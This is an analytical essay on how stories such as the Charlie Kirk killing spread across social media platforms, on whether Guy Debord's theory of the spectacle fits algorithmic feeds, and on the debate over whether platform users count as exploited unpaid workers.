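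Some creators also bring audiences together. Hugo Travers, who makes short explanatory videos in France as HugoDécrypte, reaches 28% of people under 35, twice the share reached by TF1, the country's largest private television channel, or the newspaper Le Figaro. Young French people who use different apps may therefore still see the same explanation of an event.

In the United States, the creators people mention most tend to be partisan, but a single partisan video can still become known across the country. In December 2025, the right-wing YouTuber Nick Shirley alleged in a video that there was fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. It had more than 100 million views, Vice President J. D. Vance promoted it, and federal investigations followed, although the Reuters Institute describes the evidence as limited.

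### How stories move between platforms

Most large stories appear on more than one platform. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) traces 2,513 political narratives on TikTok, X and Truth Social, the social network founded by Donald Trump. Of these, 2,492 (99.2%) appeared on at least two of the three platforms.

To find these narratives, researchers reduced posts to the claims they made and grouped claims with the same meaning. One group covered the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump at his Florida golf course. Posts on X reported that prosecutors had charged the suspect, Ryan Routh, while some TikTok videos suggested that he was part of a larger conspiracy. The method counts these as one narrative, although someone who saw only the TikTok videos would have a different idea of what happened. The 99.2% is therefore closer to a measure of topic overlap than of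 agreement. It also excludes narratives with too little activity to date their first appearance, which are probably less likely to have spread.

Stories do not reach all platforms at the same time. *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (2025) used 5.7 million posts from the 2024 US election to link users who had taken up the same narratives, even across platforms. It then predicted where a narrative would appear in the next 3 to 14 days by checking whether it had reached users with similar interests elsewhere. Given one case where the narrative appeared and one where it didn't, the model rated the first as more likely about 88% of the time.

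The model reached 97% of its full accuracy with data on only 2.9% of active users. Data on a small group is therefore enough to track much of the movement between platforms, although this does not prove that the group causes it. When applied to past data, the model detected false rumours about immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, days before they became widely known.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk

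On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a prominent American conservative activist, as he spoke at Utah Valley University. Bystanders' videos of the shooting spread at once. Fortune (2025) described an American professor whose sons texted her about the killing when school ended. When she told them there were no reports that he had died, one replied that he had seen the video and that nobody could have survived.

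News of Charlie Kirk's killing quickly spread far beyond the United States. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Ripple Effects of the Charlie Kirk Assassination in the Canadian Information Ecosystem* (2026) includes a survey of 1,459 Canadians, taken about seven weeks after his death. Before he died, 28% had known who Kirk was, but 88% had heard about the killing. Where people came across the most discussion of it differed by age. Among those aged 18 to 34, 67% said social media and 8% said television, compared with 24% and 47% among those aged 55 and over.

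Many of them had also seen the same footage. About half of Canadians aged 13 to 18 watched a video of the killing, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Half of Canadian teens watched Charlie Kirk assassination video online*. They watched the same few seconds on separate phones, which recalls Debord's claim that the spectacle unites people while keeping them separate.

The footage did not show why the gunman had done it, and people on X were posting explanations before the authorities had identified a suspect. The Canadian researchers looked for the earliest posts making particular claims. Within 19 minutes of the shooting, someone had linked it to transgender people. Within 25 minutes, another user had suggested that the gunman might be a Groyper, a follower of the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes. A post blaming left-wing media and politicians for creating the climate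 for such an attack appeared after 44 minutes.

On TikTok, the researchers found the claim about the left just under seven hours after the shooting and the Groyper claim almost two days after it. TikTok videos about a transgender link also came later than the posts on X. Most of the videos about this link were reactions to a Wall Street Journal report, later amended, about messages on the gunman's ammunition, so an established newspaper helped spread that explanation too.

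The researchers conclude that accounts of the killing started on X and gained most of their audience on TikTok. This order is plausible, but they collected the two sets of posts differently, which weakens the evidence. They found 813,407 X posts by keyword search, but gathered 10,937 TikTok videos by starting from a search and following the app's recommendations to related videos. The TikTok method favours popular videos and could easily miss the first, obscure ones. TikTok videos received more likes per post, but the report's totals are inconsistent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

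The main claims were still the same on both platforms. The researchers used language models to extract claims from the posts and group them, then chose 17 that each expressed a distinct view of the event. They included "People celebrated that Charlie Kirk died", "Leftists are responsible for the murder of Charlie Kirk" and "The right does not care about free speech". More posts disputed these claims than supported them. Arguing against a claim also spreads it, so people on opposite sides could learn of the same accusations without agreeing on any of them.

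Canadians' beliefs followed a similar pattern. Of those who had heard about the killing, 69% thought it was politically motivated, but 25% thought it was likely part of a wider extremist plot and 11% thought it was likely staged or faked. About a third said they had seen false information. Some of them mentioned claims that the gunman came from the radical left, and almost as many mentioned claims that Trump's movement or someone close to Kirk was responsible.

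After three recent shootings, the version of events people saw depended partly on whom they followed. Chan, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Politicization After the Kirk, Tumbler Ridge, and Montreal Shootings*, compared posts by Canadian news outlets, politicians and influencers, and by prominent American influencers, in the 72 hours after Kirk's death and after the two shootings in Canada. They used language models to separate factual updates from posts that explained a shooting through someone's gender, religion or ideology, or blamed a group for it.

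In Kirk's case, such posts accounted for 79% of all engagement with Canadian influencers and 7% of engagement with Canadian news outlets. Across all three shootings, they made up 29% of posts and 46% of engagement, and almost all of that engagement went to influencers. People who followed news outlets would mostly have learned what the police had established, while those who followed influencers would mostly have seen claims about who was to blame.

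This study does not isolate the effect of recommender systems, because people may have found the influencers' posts through accounts they already followed. Chan and colleagues also selected the American influencers for their prominence, which would tend to raise their share of engagement.

Attention to factual reports was also highly concentrated. After the Montreal shooting in June 2026, five TikTok videos received 52% of all engagement with factual updates from accredited news outlets. Whether the facts become widely known may therefore depend on a few videos doing unusually well. As in MusicLab, a small early advantage could decide which videos succeed.

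A shared narrative also requires people to know what others know and think, and feeds may be a poor guide to this. The Canadian survey asked people how they had felt about Kirk's death and what reactions they remembered seeing online:

| Reaction | Felt it themselves | Remembered it online |
|---|---|---|
| Condemnation of violence | 19% | 4% |
| Concern about society | 15% | 7% |
| Anger, disgust or outrage | 19% | 29% |
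| Happiness or relief | 5% | 15% |

Happiness was three times as common in the reactions people remembered seeing online as in the feelings they reported. Ranking could explain part of the gap, since anger attracts engagement. But people with strong feelings are also more likely to post, extreme reactions are easier to remember, and Canadians saw many posts by Americans, who may have felt differently. Some people may also have been unwilling to say in a survey that they were pleased.

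## What did Debord mean by the spectacle, and does a feed fit it?

The footage of Charlie Kirk's death reached a mass audience on separate phones, which is roughly how Guy Debord thought the spectacle worked.

Guy Debord (1931–1994) helped found the Situationist International in 1957, a small group of artists and writers that soon turned to revolutionary politics. Bunyard (2025), in *An Introduction to Guy Debord’s The Society of the Spectacle*, traces the idea of the spectacle to Debord's early complaint that in art, the artist creates while the audience only watches. Debord's first film, from 1952, showed nothing but a black or white screen and ended with 24 minutes of silence, to test how much boredom an audience would accept. By the 1960s he thought most people were spectators of their own society too, because they kept it going through their work but had no say in where it was heading.

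Bunyard reads Debord's "spectacle" as a description of what happens when people lose control of powers that they create together. He says the screens, shop windows and entertainment that people often take the word to mean are only its most visible part. On his reading, Debord's book also makes little sense without its demand for revolution. Debord wanted workers' councils to replace bosses, party leaders and the state.

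### Theses 1, 4 and 34

Debord wrote *The Society of the Spectacle* as a series of short numbered theses. In the first, he claims that in modern societies "life is presented as an immense accumulation of spectacles" and that representation has replaced what people once lived directly (trans. Ken Knabb, Bureau of Public Secrets). He adapted the quoted line from the opening of *Capital*, where Karl Marx describes the wealth of capitalist societies as an immense accumulation of commodities, or goods produced for sale.

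In thesis 4 Debord adds that the spectacle is "a social relation between people that is mediated by images", not a collection of images. Marx had described capital as a social relation between people that is mediated by things. A family photo album is not a spectacle in this sense, because the people in it took the pictures and know one another without them. An election that most voters follow only on television is closer to what Debord meant, because voters and candidates deal with each other through pictures that somebody else has chosen.

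In thesis 34, Debord defines the spectacle as "capital accumulated to the point that it becomes image". For Marx, capital is wealth invested to make more wealth. Debord thought that once factories could produce far more than people needed to survive, companies had to create new wants as well. A car maker sells a picture of freedom along with the car, and advertisers, film studios and broadcasters turn such pictures into an industry.

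All three theses depend on Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, the way relations between people come to look like properties of things. A coat's price depends on what people do, including how much the tailor earns and how many others want the coat, but it seems to belong to the coat just as its colour does. People then arrange their lives around prices their own actions have produced. Debord thought the same thing had happened to social life as a whole.

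A like count is a rough modern parallel. It looks like a property of the video, but it also depends on how many people the ranking showed it to.

### The concentrated, diffuse and integrated spectacle

In *Society of the Spectacle*, Debord (1967) distinguished two forms of spectacle. One, the concentrated spectacle, belongs to dictatorships. The state offers one image of the good life, usually embodied by the leader, and uses the police against anyone who rejects it. His example was China, where everyone had to study Mao.

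The diffuse spectacle is found in countries with an abundance of goods, above all the United States. People there choose between products, each sold with a promise of happiness, and these promises can conflict. For example, the ideal of the car requires roads that destroy the old city centres which the ideal of the city would preserve like museums.

In *Comments on the Society of the Spectacle* (1988), Debord added a third form, the integrated spectacle. It combines the other two and, he thought, had developed first in France and Italy. Its centre of control is hidden, with no known leader or clear ideology, and it reaches into almost everything people make and do. He listed five features: constant technological renewal, the merging of state and economy, general secrecy, lies that nobody can answer, and a permanent present in which people forget the recent past.

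Some of these features are easy to find on today's platforms. ByteDance's engineers described a recommender that learned from new responses within minutes. Outsiders still cannot reproduce a real feed from X's published code. Debord wrote that once the spectacle stopped talking about something for three days, it was as if it did not exist. X's eligibility rules remove posts after 48 hours, but YouTube still recommends videos that are years old.

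The other two features fit less well. Platforms label only some deepfakes, but users can publicly dispute a false claim. After Kirk's death, more posts disputed the main claims than supported them. The European Commission and New York's attorney general are both pursuing cases against TikTok, so it is hard to describe state and company as merged here, although governments and platforms may cooperate elsewhere.

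### Separation, recuperation and détournement

Debord used "separation" to mean people's loss of control over what they produce together, and the isolation that goes with it. Suppose a man works in a car factory. He has no say in what the company makes or how many cars it sells. His city is then rebuilt around traffic, and he drives home alone to a suburb where he knows few of his neighbours. He and others like him built the cars, but they experience the result as a fact of life. Debord named the car and the television as goods that isolate people in this way.

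Recuperation happens when the existing order absorbs a criticism and makes it harmless or useful. In the early 1970s, the French Socialist Party took the Situationist demand "Change Life" as a campaign slogan, according to a note to the English text of Debord's *Comments*. Debord's own papers are another example. France's culture minister classified them as a "national treasure", according to a Le Monde article translated in *Guy Debord* (BNB, 2009). Afterall describes how the national library bought them in 2011 for €2.7 million and later exhibited them, and how critics protested that this was absurd for a lifelong enemy of institutions. The purchase also kept the papers together for readers who may agree with him, so it did not make his criticism entirely harmless.

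Détournement means altering an existing work so that it carries an opposing message. The Situationists did this to comic strips, and Debord did it to Marx in thesis 1 of *The Society of the Spectacle*. A 1956 guide to the method, available on the Bureau of Public Secrets website, recommended using the whole literary and artistic heritage for partisan propaganda.

Recording a new video to a popular sound on TikTok resembles détournement in technique, but most people who do it want to join a trend. Setting a company's cheerful jingle to footage of a river it polluted is much closer to what Debord meant.

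### Boorstin, Baudrillard and Foucault

Suppose a creator posts a video of a surprise birthday party that a cosmetics company has paid for. Four critics, each using a different well-known theory of modern media, would notice different things in it.

The American historian Daniel Boorstin used the term "pseudo-event" for an event that people stage mainly so that the media will report it. He would point out that there would have been no party without the camera. Olivier Frayssé, in a chapter of Briziarelli and Armano (2017), *The Spectacle 2.0*, thinks Boorstin's book *The Image* probably helped Debord clarify his own idea. But Boorstin treated such events as an excess that an honest society could do without. For Debord, the party would be an ordinary product of an economy that depends on selling, and a genuine party next door would also be part of that economy.

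The French theorist Jean Baudrillard went further than Debord, arguing that images had stopped representing anything and now referred only to other images, which he called simulation. The creator has copied the party from other party videos, and viewers will copy it in turn, so there is no original to compare it with. According to Briziarelli and Armano, Baudrillard moved away from Marxist ideas such as alienation and from the production of goods. Debord could not accept the idea of simulation, because his politics depended on there being a real life behind the images that people could take back.

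Michel Foucault wrote in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) that modern society is one of surveillance and not of spectacle. He used "spectacle" to mean a crowd watching a few people, as in an ancient theatre. His model of surveillance was a prison where a few guards in a central tower can watch all the inmates. A feed does both, since a million people may watch a video of a party while the app records how long each of them watches.

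In 1988, Debord argued that surveillance was running into difficulty because the authorities collected more information about people than anyone had the time or intelligence to analyse. Recommender systems remove part of this difficulty by analysing every viewer's record automatically. But they do so for a narrow purpose, and their predictions about any one person are often wrong.

### Bringing the theory up to date

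Debord wrote about audiences who could not answer back, but Briziarelli and Armano argue that his theory still holds for people who can. In what they call the Spectacle 2.0, the passive spectator has become an interactive user who talks to others, makes things and often adds to a company's profits without pay. People now live much of their social life on media platforms, as well as watching the spectacle there. Consuming and producing, which Debord treated separately, have become a single activity.

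The book draws on several earlier attempts to revise Debord. McKenzie Wark suggested that the spectacle has broken into fragments, many of which users make without pay. Douglas Kellner described it as a contest between rival groups to stage events, and used Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as his main example. Christian Fuchs applied the idea of fetishism, in which shoppers see goods but not the people who made them, to social media, where users see people but not the commercial relations that shape their contact.

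Frayssé doubts that Debord can explain much about digital work. He argues that Debord was criticising Fordism, a system of mass production and mass consumption in which workers had steady jobs during the day and became consumers in the evening. Debord paid little attention to what happened in the factories and, in Frayssé's view, treated computers as just another impersonal machine.

Frayssé does find the theory useful for understanding how people now market themselves. A freelance designer has to display both their work and an attractive personality on screen, and gradually adapts to the image that sells. Debord had placed the spectacle mostly in people's free time, but for the designer it has become part of the job.

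These revisions make the theory fit a feed better, but they also make it harder to test. If passive viewing and active posting both count as the spectacle, the fact that users are active is no longer evidence against the theory.

### Four claims about a feed

To see how much of the theory a feed supports, it helps to divide it into claims that evidence can bear on:

1. People live much of their lives through representations.
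2. Spectators are passive.
3. The images serve the accumulation of capital.
4. The spectacle unites people only in their separation.

Bunyard might object that such a list leaves out Debord's revolutionary aims. But someone could accept Debord's politics and still want to know whether his description is accurate.

### Life through representations

Instagram users now spend most of their time on it watching strangers. Debord wrote that celebrities specialise in seeming to live, acting out the travel and freedom that their admirers' jobs leave no room for. A travel creator with a million followers does something similar, although followers may also use the videos to plan a trip.

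Debord also thought that society had moved from valuing what people are to valuing what they have, and then to valuing how they appear. A diner who picks a restaurant because it will look good on video fits this description. The research on likes partly supports Debord's claim, since expected likes affect when people post, but it did not test whether people arrange their lives to have something to post.

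The time people spend on feeds counts against the strongest version of the claim. Debord wrote that the spectacle takes up most of the time people spend outside work. A typical user of the Chinese short-video app spends 1.8 hours a day on it, which is about 11% of a 16-hour waking day, or 36% of five hours of free time. People also use other apps and watch television, so the total is higher, but these figures do not show that direct experience has disappeared.

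Representations can also lead back to direct experience. Someone who watches a video about sourdough may bake a loaf and share it with the neighbours. Debord anticipated this objection, arguing that images and real activity shape each other, so neither exists in a pure form. The baker may want the loaf to look like the one in the video, but still kneads real dough and makes real bread.

Experiments can partly test Debord's prediction that the more people contemplate, the less they live. If he was right, people who watch less should gain something. Results from the Douyin experiment were mixed. People who switched off personalisation reported working more efficiently, but those who gave up the app reported poorer mental health.

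By "living", Debord meant something closer to having control over one's own time, which neither outcome quite captures. The best evidence on that comes from Allcott and colleagues, who attribute about a third of social media use to habit and self-control problems. By that estimate, people lack control over a good deal of their time on social media, though not most of it.

### The passive spectator

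For Debord, the spectacle is the opposite of dialogue because it allows no reply. Much about a feed fits this, since many people watch without ever posting and the system chooses what comes next. His 1988 description of a flow of images, in which someone else chooses the direction and rhythm and leaves the viewer no time to think, could also apply to TikTok.

However, the claim is false if taken literally. Users can comment on a video, reply to other comments or post a video in response, and creators often reply. Each swipe also influences what the user sees next, whereas a television viewer in 1967 could not change what came on next by watching.

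A viewer can influence a feed without discussing anything with anyone. If someone comments under a cooking video that the oven is too hot, the cook can read the comment and argue. When someone swipes the video away, the system records a number and uses it in a formula that the viewer didn't choose. Users in the bedtime experiment on the Chinese app also influenced their feeds by watching, but they had no say in whether the company should run the experiment.

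The French philosopher Jacques Rancière rejects the idea that watching is passive. *The Emancipated Spectator* begins with the paradox that theatre cannot exist without spectators, yet its critics think being a spectator is bad. They assume that spectators do not know how the performance came about and do not act. Rancière replies that spectators observe, compare and interpret, and connect what they see with what they already know. A Times Higher Education review of the book, also titled *The Emancipated Spectator*, connects this argument to Debord's picture of the masses. *Encountering Art* (Beech, 2010) describes Rancière as siding with the pupil against the teacher, and with untrained intelligence against the expert.

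Some of the experiments support Rancière. People who used Liu and colleagues' copy of YouTube did not simply absorb the slant of its recommendations. Some X users also reply to posts that conflict with their values, presumably often to disagree.

Other results suggest that viewers' independence has limits. Few Reddit users realised that a post's position had affected their choices, and switching on X's algorithmic feed shifted some people's opinions. Even people who interpret every post intelligently may still not know which posts the ranking left out.

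Rancière's objection is therefore strong against the idea that spectators are stupid or helpless, but weaker against Debord's complaint about power. Even when a viewer sees through an advertisement, the company decides how many to show.

### Images in the service of capital

A feed supports Debord most strongly on this point. Meta, TikTok and YouTube make money from advertising, so they gain when people watch for longer. TikTok withheld a safeguard from some users partly to learn whether a safer feed would reduce daily use.

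Platforms sometimes give up engagement. They remove violent material that some people would watch, and YouTube surveys viewers to find videos they regret watching. A company might do this to keep users and advertisers for longer, in which case the aim is still profit. To tell whether it had any other aim, an outsider would need to find cases where it accepted a lasting loss, but platforms rarely publish the figures that would show this.

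Debord thought that images not only made money but also justified the system that produced them, and he called the spectacle the ruling order's "monologue of self-praise". This describes an advertisement well but a feed only partly. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on X's algorithm made people more critical of the investigations of Trump and more sympathetic to the Kremlin's view of the war in Ukraine, neither of which clearly praises the American order.

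Debord had two answers to such cases. He regarded contests between parties that would run the same economy as sham fights, so in his view a shift towards Trump would not count as a challenge to the system. He also wrote that dissatisfaction had become a commodity. A platform can sell an advertisement beside a video that attacks advertising, but this only shows that the platform earned something from the attack. The video may also persuade people to vote for a tax on the platform, and we could not tell from the advertising revenue which effect was larger.

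### United in separation

Debord claimed in thesis 29 that spectators are linked only by their one-way relationship to a common centre. Television in 1967 fitted this well, because one station sent the same programme to every home. A feed also has a centre, the company's servers, but it sends each person different videos. In Debord's terms that can be worse than television, because viewers are just as separated and share less.

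The word "only" makes the claim hard to defend, because people send videos to friends, and their talk has moved into group chats rather than stopped. That talk may even begin with something from a feed.

Bursztyn and colleagues' study of students supports Debord better, though it was not designed to test his ideas. The average TikTok user would have paid for everyone on campus to leave the platform together, but wanted to be paid to leave alone. The students shared an interest that none of them could act on individually. This is close to what Debord meant by separation, which concerned people's inability to control what they collectively sustain more than it concerned loneliness.

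The match with Debord's spectacle is imperfect. Many of the students were no worse off for having the app, and some probably stayed because they valued the contact with friends. Students could also try to organise a boycott, although it would have to be large to work.

### Could any observation count against the theory?

In 1988 Debord wrote that critics had accused him of inventing the spectacle and had always accused him of exaggerating its depth and unity. A more serious objection is that no observation could count against his theory.

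Debord's idea of the spectacle fits anything a user might do, so it doesn't help predict what she will do. If she watches in silence, she is passive, and if she posts, she adds to the supply of images. If she posts an attack on the platform, the platform has turned her dissatisfaction into a commodity. In 1988 Debord added that no part of society now escaped the spectacle, so even deleting the app would not put her outside it.

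Bunyard offers a partial defence, arguing that Debord was trying to give voice to a condition and to the demand for a different life, rather than to analyse the economy in detail. On this reading, the theory is more like a point of view than a hypothesis, and readers can judge it by whether it directs their attention to things that matter. It does raise useful questions about a feed, such as who sets the weights and what users could do if they disliked them.

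But Debord also made factual claims, which need evidence like any others. He wrote in *Comments* that no place remained where people could discuss what concerned them, whether in a café or among workers at a company. In thesis 203, which Bunyard quotes, he also warned that "spectacle" could become a "hollow formula" for explaining and denouncing everything in the abstract.

One way to avoid this is to decide in advance what would count for and against the theory in a particular case. The two cases below are invented, and they are hard for Debord's theory because in both a feed leads people to do something together.

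### A protest video

A landlord tries to evict 40 families from a block of flats, and a tenant films the bailiffs breaking down a door. The feed shows the video to 2 million people. The following Saturday, 3,000 of them come to a demonstration outside the landlord's office.

The theory would gain support if the video led only to more viewing. That is true of most of the audience, since the 3,000 are 0.15% of those who saw it. The platform earns money from the advertisements around the video, and a clothing company might print the tenant's words on a T-shirt, which would be a clear example of recuperation.

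The theory would lose support if people who had met through the video later made decisions together. Suppose 200 of the demonstrators form a tenants' union that meets every month and stops the eviction. They have talked to one another and gained some control over their own lives, two things that Debord said the spectacle prevented. This would count against the theory even if the platform also made money.

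Writers who have applied Debord to the internet disagree about how much to expect from such cases. In his preface to Briziarelli and Armano's book, Kellner writes that some media spectacles become tools of political change and others are mere hype, and he counts the 2011 uprisings among the major spectacles of the period. A chapter by Ergin Bulut and Haluk Mert Bal presents Capul TV, a channel connected with Turkey's Gezi protests, as a way of disrupting the spectacle.

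It would be hard to establish how much the video increased turnout. Some demonstrators would have heard about the eviction from neighbours, and the most committed might have come anyway. A platform could hide the video from a random group of users and compare turnout, but that would interfere with a protest.

The union would also still depend on the feed if it had no other way to reach supporters. Its first video reached 2 million people and its second might reach 5,000, and the members might never know whether the company had changed a ranking weight or people had lost interest. The drop would matter much less if they had collected phone numbers at the demonstration.

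### A private hobby group

In the second case, which isn't political, a retired electrician keeps watching videos about old radios, and the app recommends one by a woman who lives in the next town. He asks in the comments where she buys valves. A dozen people join the conversation and move to a private chat, and soon they are meeting in a church hall on the first Saturday of every month to repair radios.

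The feed fits Debord's theory up to the point where the members meet in the hall. The system chose the video to hold the electrician's attention, and the company profited while he watched. In the hall, by contrast, the members use their hands, decide for themselves what to work on, know one another without the help of images and don't need an audience.

Debord would probably have been suspicious of the hobby itself. He thought that leisure still depended on work and was no real escape from it. He also mocked people who collected key chains that manufacturers had made for collecting, comparing their devotion to religious fervour. A group that met to compare limited-edition trainers might deserve some of this mockery, since its members would mainly be buying what a company had told them was rare.

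The radio group also buys things, such as solder and spare parts, but it uses them to save old machines from being thrown away. If Debord's followers counted the group as part of the spectacle just because its members live in a capitalist society, the word would no longer distinguish the church hall from the feed. Yet the two clearly differ, since the electrician would lose his videos if the app closed tomorrow but could still go to the hall on Saturday.

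## Are users producers, consumers or unpaid workers?

The app could sell advertisements because the retired electrician was watching videos about old radios. He would probably consider this leisure, but several media theorists would call it work, and some would add that the company was exploiting him.

Whether users are called customers or unpaid workers affects what they can ask for. Customers who dislike a service can ask for a better one, while unpaid workers can ask for wages or part ownership of the company.

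### From the audience commodity to the prosumer

The Canadian economist Dallas Smythe began the debate by asking what advertisers buy from a television station. In *Communications*, Smythe (1977) answered that they buy the attention of audiences of a known size, age and income at a known time. He called this product the audience commodity. He described the programmes as a "free lunch" that attracts viewers, like the snacks saloons once put out to bring in drinkers.

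Smythe also thought that viewers worked for the advertisers, because they learned which brands to buy and spent their income accordingly. They also paid to do this work, and in Canada in 1975 they bore about three times as much of the cost as broadcasters and cable operators did. Smythe concluded that almost all waking time under modern capitalism was work time, a claim that later critics found hard to accept.

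In *The Third Wave* (1980), the American futurist Alvin Toffler coined the word "prosumer" for someone who both produces and consumes the same goods, such as a person who sews their own clothes. He expected prosumers to become more independent of large companies. His idea gives users an active role that Smythe's viewers lacked, but it does not address what happens when a company owns the tools people produce with and sells advertising on them.

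Sut Jhally and Bill Livant's *Watching as Working*, first published in 1986, adds arithmetic to Smythe's theory. Suppose a network pays $400,000 for a half-hour comedy and sells twelve 30-second advertisements in it at $100,000 each. The first four advertisements cover the cost of the programme, and the other eight bring in a surplus of $800,000. Jhally and Livant regard the programme as the audience's wage, so viewers watch four advertisements for themselves and eight for the network.

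The network can increase its surplus by cutting a minute from the comedy and selling two more advertisements. It can also make the same minutes more valuable by attracting the viewers advertisers want. At the time, car makers would pay about $7 per thousand viewers for sport and $4 for ordinary evening programmes, because sport reached more of the men who bought cars. Personalised advertising can target buyers much more precisely, since two people who watch the same video can see different advertisements.

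Jhally and Livant admit that the comparison with a job is imperfect. Viewers sign no contract, and nobody can make them stay in the room during the advertisements.

These accounts concern people who watch, whereas Terranova (2000), in *Free labor*, examined people who make things online. Terranova called users' unpaid, voluntary and "sometimes exploited" labour the most consistent trait of the internet economy. One example is America Online, which had about 15,000 volunteers. In 1999 seven of them asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages for hosting its chat rooms.

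The sociologists George Ritzer and Nathan Jurgenson argued in 2010 that prosumption, the mixing of production and consumption, had always been part of capitalism. Diners in a fast-food restaurant carry their own trays. The difference online was that users did much of the work without pay and companies gave much of the product away. Ritzer and Jurgenson also doubted that the old idea of exploitation fitted people who seemed to enjoy what they were doing.

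### Posts, data and attention

Much of the later argument runs together three things that users produce:

| Product | Who produces it | What the platform does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | The minority who publish something | Fills the feed |
| Behavioural data | Everyone who uses the app | Predicts responses, and chooses posts and advertisements |
| Attention | Everyone who watches | Sells it to advertisers |

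A ranking system needs posts, but not from every user, and the company can fill part of the feed with professional or AI-made videos. The system needs behavioural data from far more people, including those who only watch, because it predicts each person's responses mostly from what they did before.

Advertisers pay for users' attention, but the ranking system uses that attention only in the form of data. An automated test account run by researchers shows the difference. It can change its own feed by watching videos, so it produces data, but advertisers have no one to persuade.

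Saha (2020), in *Engels's Theory of Social Murder and the Spectacle of Fascism*, argues that users perform labour because their responses train the recommender's algorithms. Users do make this contribution, and television viewers did not. But Saha relies on research into interactive machine learning, in which people try different inputs and watch the results to steer a model. Someone who leaves a video running while they answer the door also trains the recommender, and it is odd to call that work.

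### Fuchs's case for exploitation

The media theorist Christian Fuchs has made the best-known argument that platforms exploit their users. It has four steps:

1. Users create posts, social connections and data while they are on the platform.
2. The platform turns these into a product and sells advertisers access to the users.
3. The platform pays the users nothing.
4. The platform therefore appropriates their surplus labour, which in Marx's theory is exploitation.

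Surplus labour is the part of a worker's time for which the employer does not pay. Marx measured exploitation by comparing it with the paid part:

rate of exploitation = unpaid hours ÷ paid hours

The rate of exploitation is unpaid working time divided by paid working time. If an employee works eight hours and earns the equivalent of what they produce in five, the other three hours are unpaid and the rate is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. If a Facebook user's paid hours are zero, Fuchs calls the rate infinite. This result comes from dividing by zero paid hours and doesn't measure how much users suffer. By this measure, someone who spends a minute a day on Facebook is as exploited as someone who spends six hours.

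Fuchs can accept that users are active, unlike Debord's passive spectator, because in his view their activity produces what the platform sells.

### Is unpaid activity exploitation?

David Hesmondhalgh, who studies the media industries, objects that people do many useful things without pay. Amateur football coaches give up their evenings to train children, some of whom professional clubs later hire. Few people would say that the clubs exploited the coaches. Hesmondhalgh does object to unpaid internships in the media, because they hold down wages and favour young people whose families can support them. So in his view, unpaid work is unjust only when something besides the lack of a wage makes it so.

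The main defence in *With or Without Marx?* (Fuchs, 2012) is that exploitation does not require a wage. Enslaved people received no wage, and unpaid housework has supported employers for generations. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only employees can be exploited, but a weaker one to Hesmondhalgh, who accepts that some unpaid work is unjust. He asks why using Facebook resembles those cases more than it resembles unpaid football coaching.

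Fuchs argues that users are coerced, though much more mildly than slaves were. He accepts that slavery rested on violence, whereas a person who leaves Facebook risks becoming isolated. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among American students gives this some support, but many of the students were no worse off than if the apps had not existed. It is hard to see how those students were coerced.

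Hesmondhalgh also draws on the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who argues that exploitation requires one group to prosper because another is deprived. A factory owner gains if poverty forces people to accept low wages, but a platform generally gains when its users have more money, because advertisers pay more to reach them. Fuchs could reply that users are deprived of ownership of the platform, whatever their income, though the same is true of customers at most shops.

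Sørensen (2024), in *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies*, agrees with Fuchs that using digital media can be productive labour, but criticises him for extending the idea to most human activities. If cooking dinner, chatting to a friend and working in a factory all count, the concept no longer distinguishes exploited people from anyone else. Sørensen would limit it to activity, paid or unpaid, that a company has built into its own production process.

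### Does the money come from users' time?

Arvidsson and Colleoni (2012), in *Value in informational capitalism and on the internet*, argue that the value of what users create depends more on relationships and reputation than on the hours they put in, and that social media companies turn this value into money mostly through the financial markets. For example, a comedian's two-minute video can attract a devoted following, while someone who posts all day may have no audience.

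They also calculated that Facebook's 2010 profit of $355 million came to about $0.70 for each of its 500 million users, which seemed too little to count as infinite exploitation.

Fuchs replied that they had confused value with price. For Marx, labour time measures a product's value, and the price is whatever it later sells for. If 500 million users each spent 15 minutes a day on Facebook, or about 90 hours a year, they would put in 45 billion unpaid hours a year, however little money Facebook made from them. A worker whose employer fails to sell the goods has still done the work. Relationships and reputations also take time to build.

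Fuchs agreed that financial markets mattered. In June 2012 investors valued Facebook at $70 billion, 70 times its profit for the previous year. But he regarded the share price as a bet on future profits, which would still have to come from selling access to users. Facebook has since built a large advertising business, which supports him on this point.

Advertising prices support Fuchs's argument less well. He compared the cost of advertising on Google to people searching for Michael Jackson and for Cat Power, a less famous singer. The first campaign would cost about €1,000 a day and the second about €34. He took this as a sign that searches on which users spend more time bring in more money. But the first campaign would also attract nearly 30 times as many clicks, so each click would cost roughly €8 in both cases. The first campaign would cost more because more people searched for Michael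 Jackson, which does not show that an extra hour from the same person is worth more.

Fuchs also notes that "insurance", "loans" and "mortgage" were among Google's most expensive search terms. A minute spent looking for a mortgage can evidently bring in far more advertising revenue than an hour spent reading about singers. Fuchs could reply that this difference affects only price, not value, but then advertising figures cannot confirm his theory of value either.

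### Is the service a wage?

Users do get something in return, including entertainment, news of their friends and a place to publish. Jhally and Livant already treated television programmes as a wage, and treating platform services the same way gives a very different answer from Fuchs's.

In 2011 Facebook had revenue of $3.711 billion and costs of $1.955 billion. If those costs count as payment in kind, they took up about 53% of the revenue. Of every twelve advertisements, a little over six paid for the service and the rest were surplus. The rate of exploitation would be:

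(3.711 − 1.955) ÷ 1.955 = 0.90, or 90%

This is probably too generous to the company, because its costs included selling advertisements as well as running the site. The more basic reply is that users can't pay rent with access to Facebook, whereas workers can spend a wage on what they choose. That is a fair reason not to call the service a wage, but it doesn't justify valuing the service at zero, which an infinite rate requires.

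### Labour or rent?

Some Marxists accept that platforms depend on users but deny that users create the money. In a chapter of Briziarelli and Armano's book, Raffaele Sciortino and Steve Wright argue that platforms collect rent.

Suppose a company that makes trainers has $20 left from each pair after paying its workers and other costs, and spends $5 of this on Instagram advertisements. According to Sciortino and Wright, the workers who made the trainers produced the whole $20, and Instagram takes its $5 as a landlord would, by charging for access to a space it controls. In their view, users make that space worth entering, and their activity is a free gift to the platform. Fuchs argues that users help to produce what the company buys with the $5.

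According to Sørensen, recent scholarship has largely converged on the rent explanation. Sørensen disagrees, arguing that a space for targeted advertising, unlike a plot of land, has to be produced, and that users' data is part of that process.

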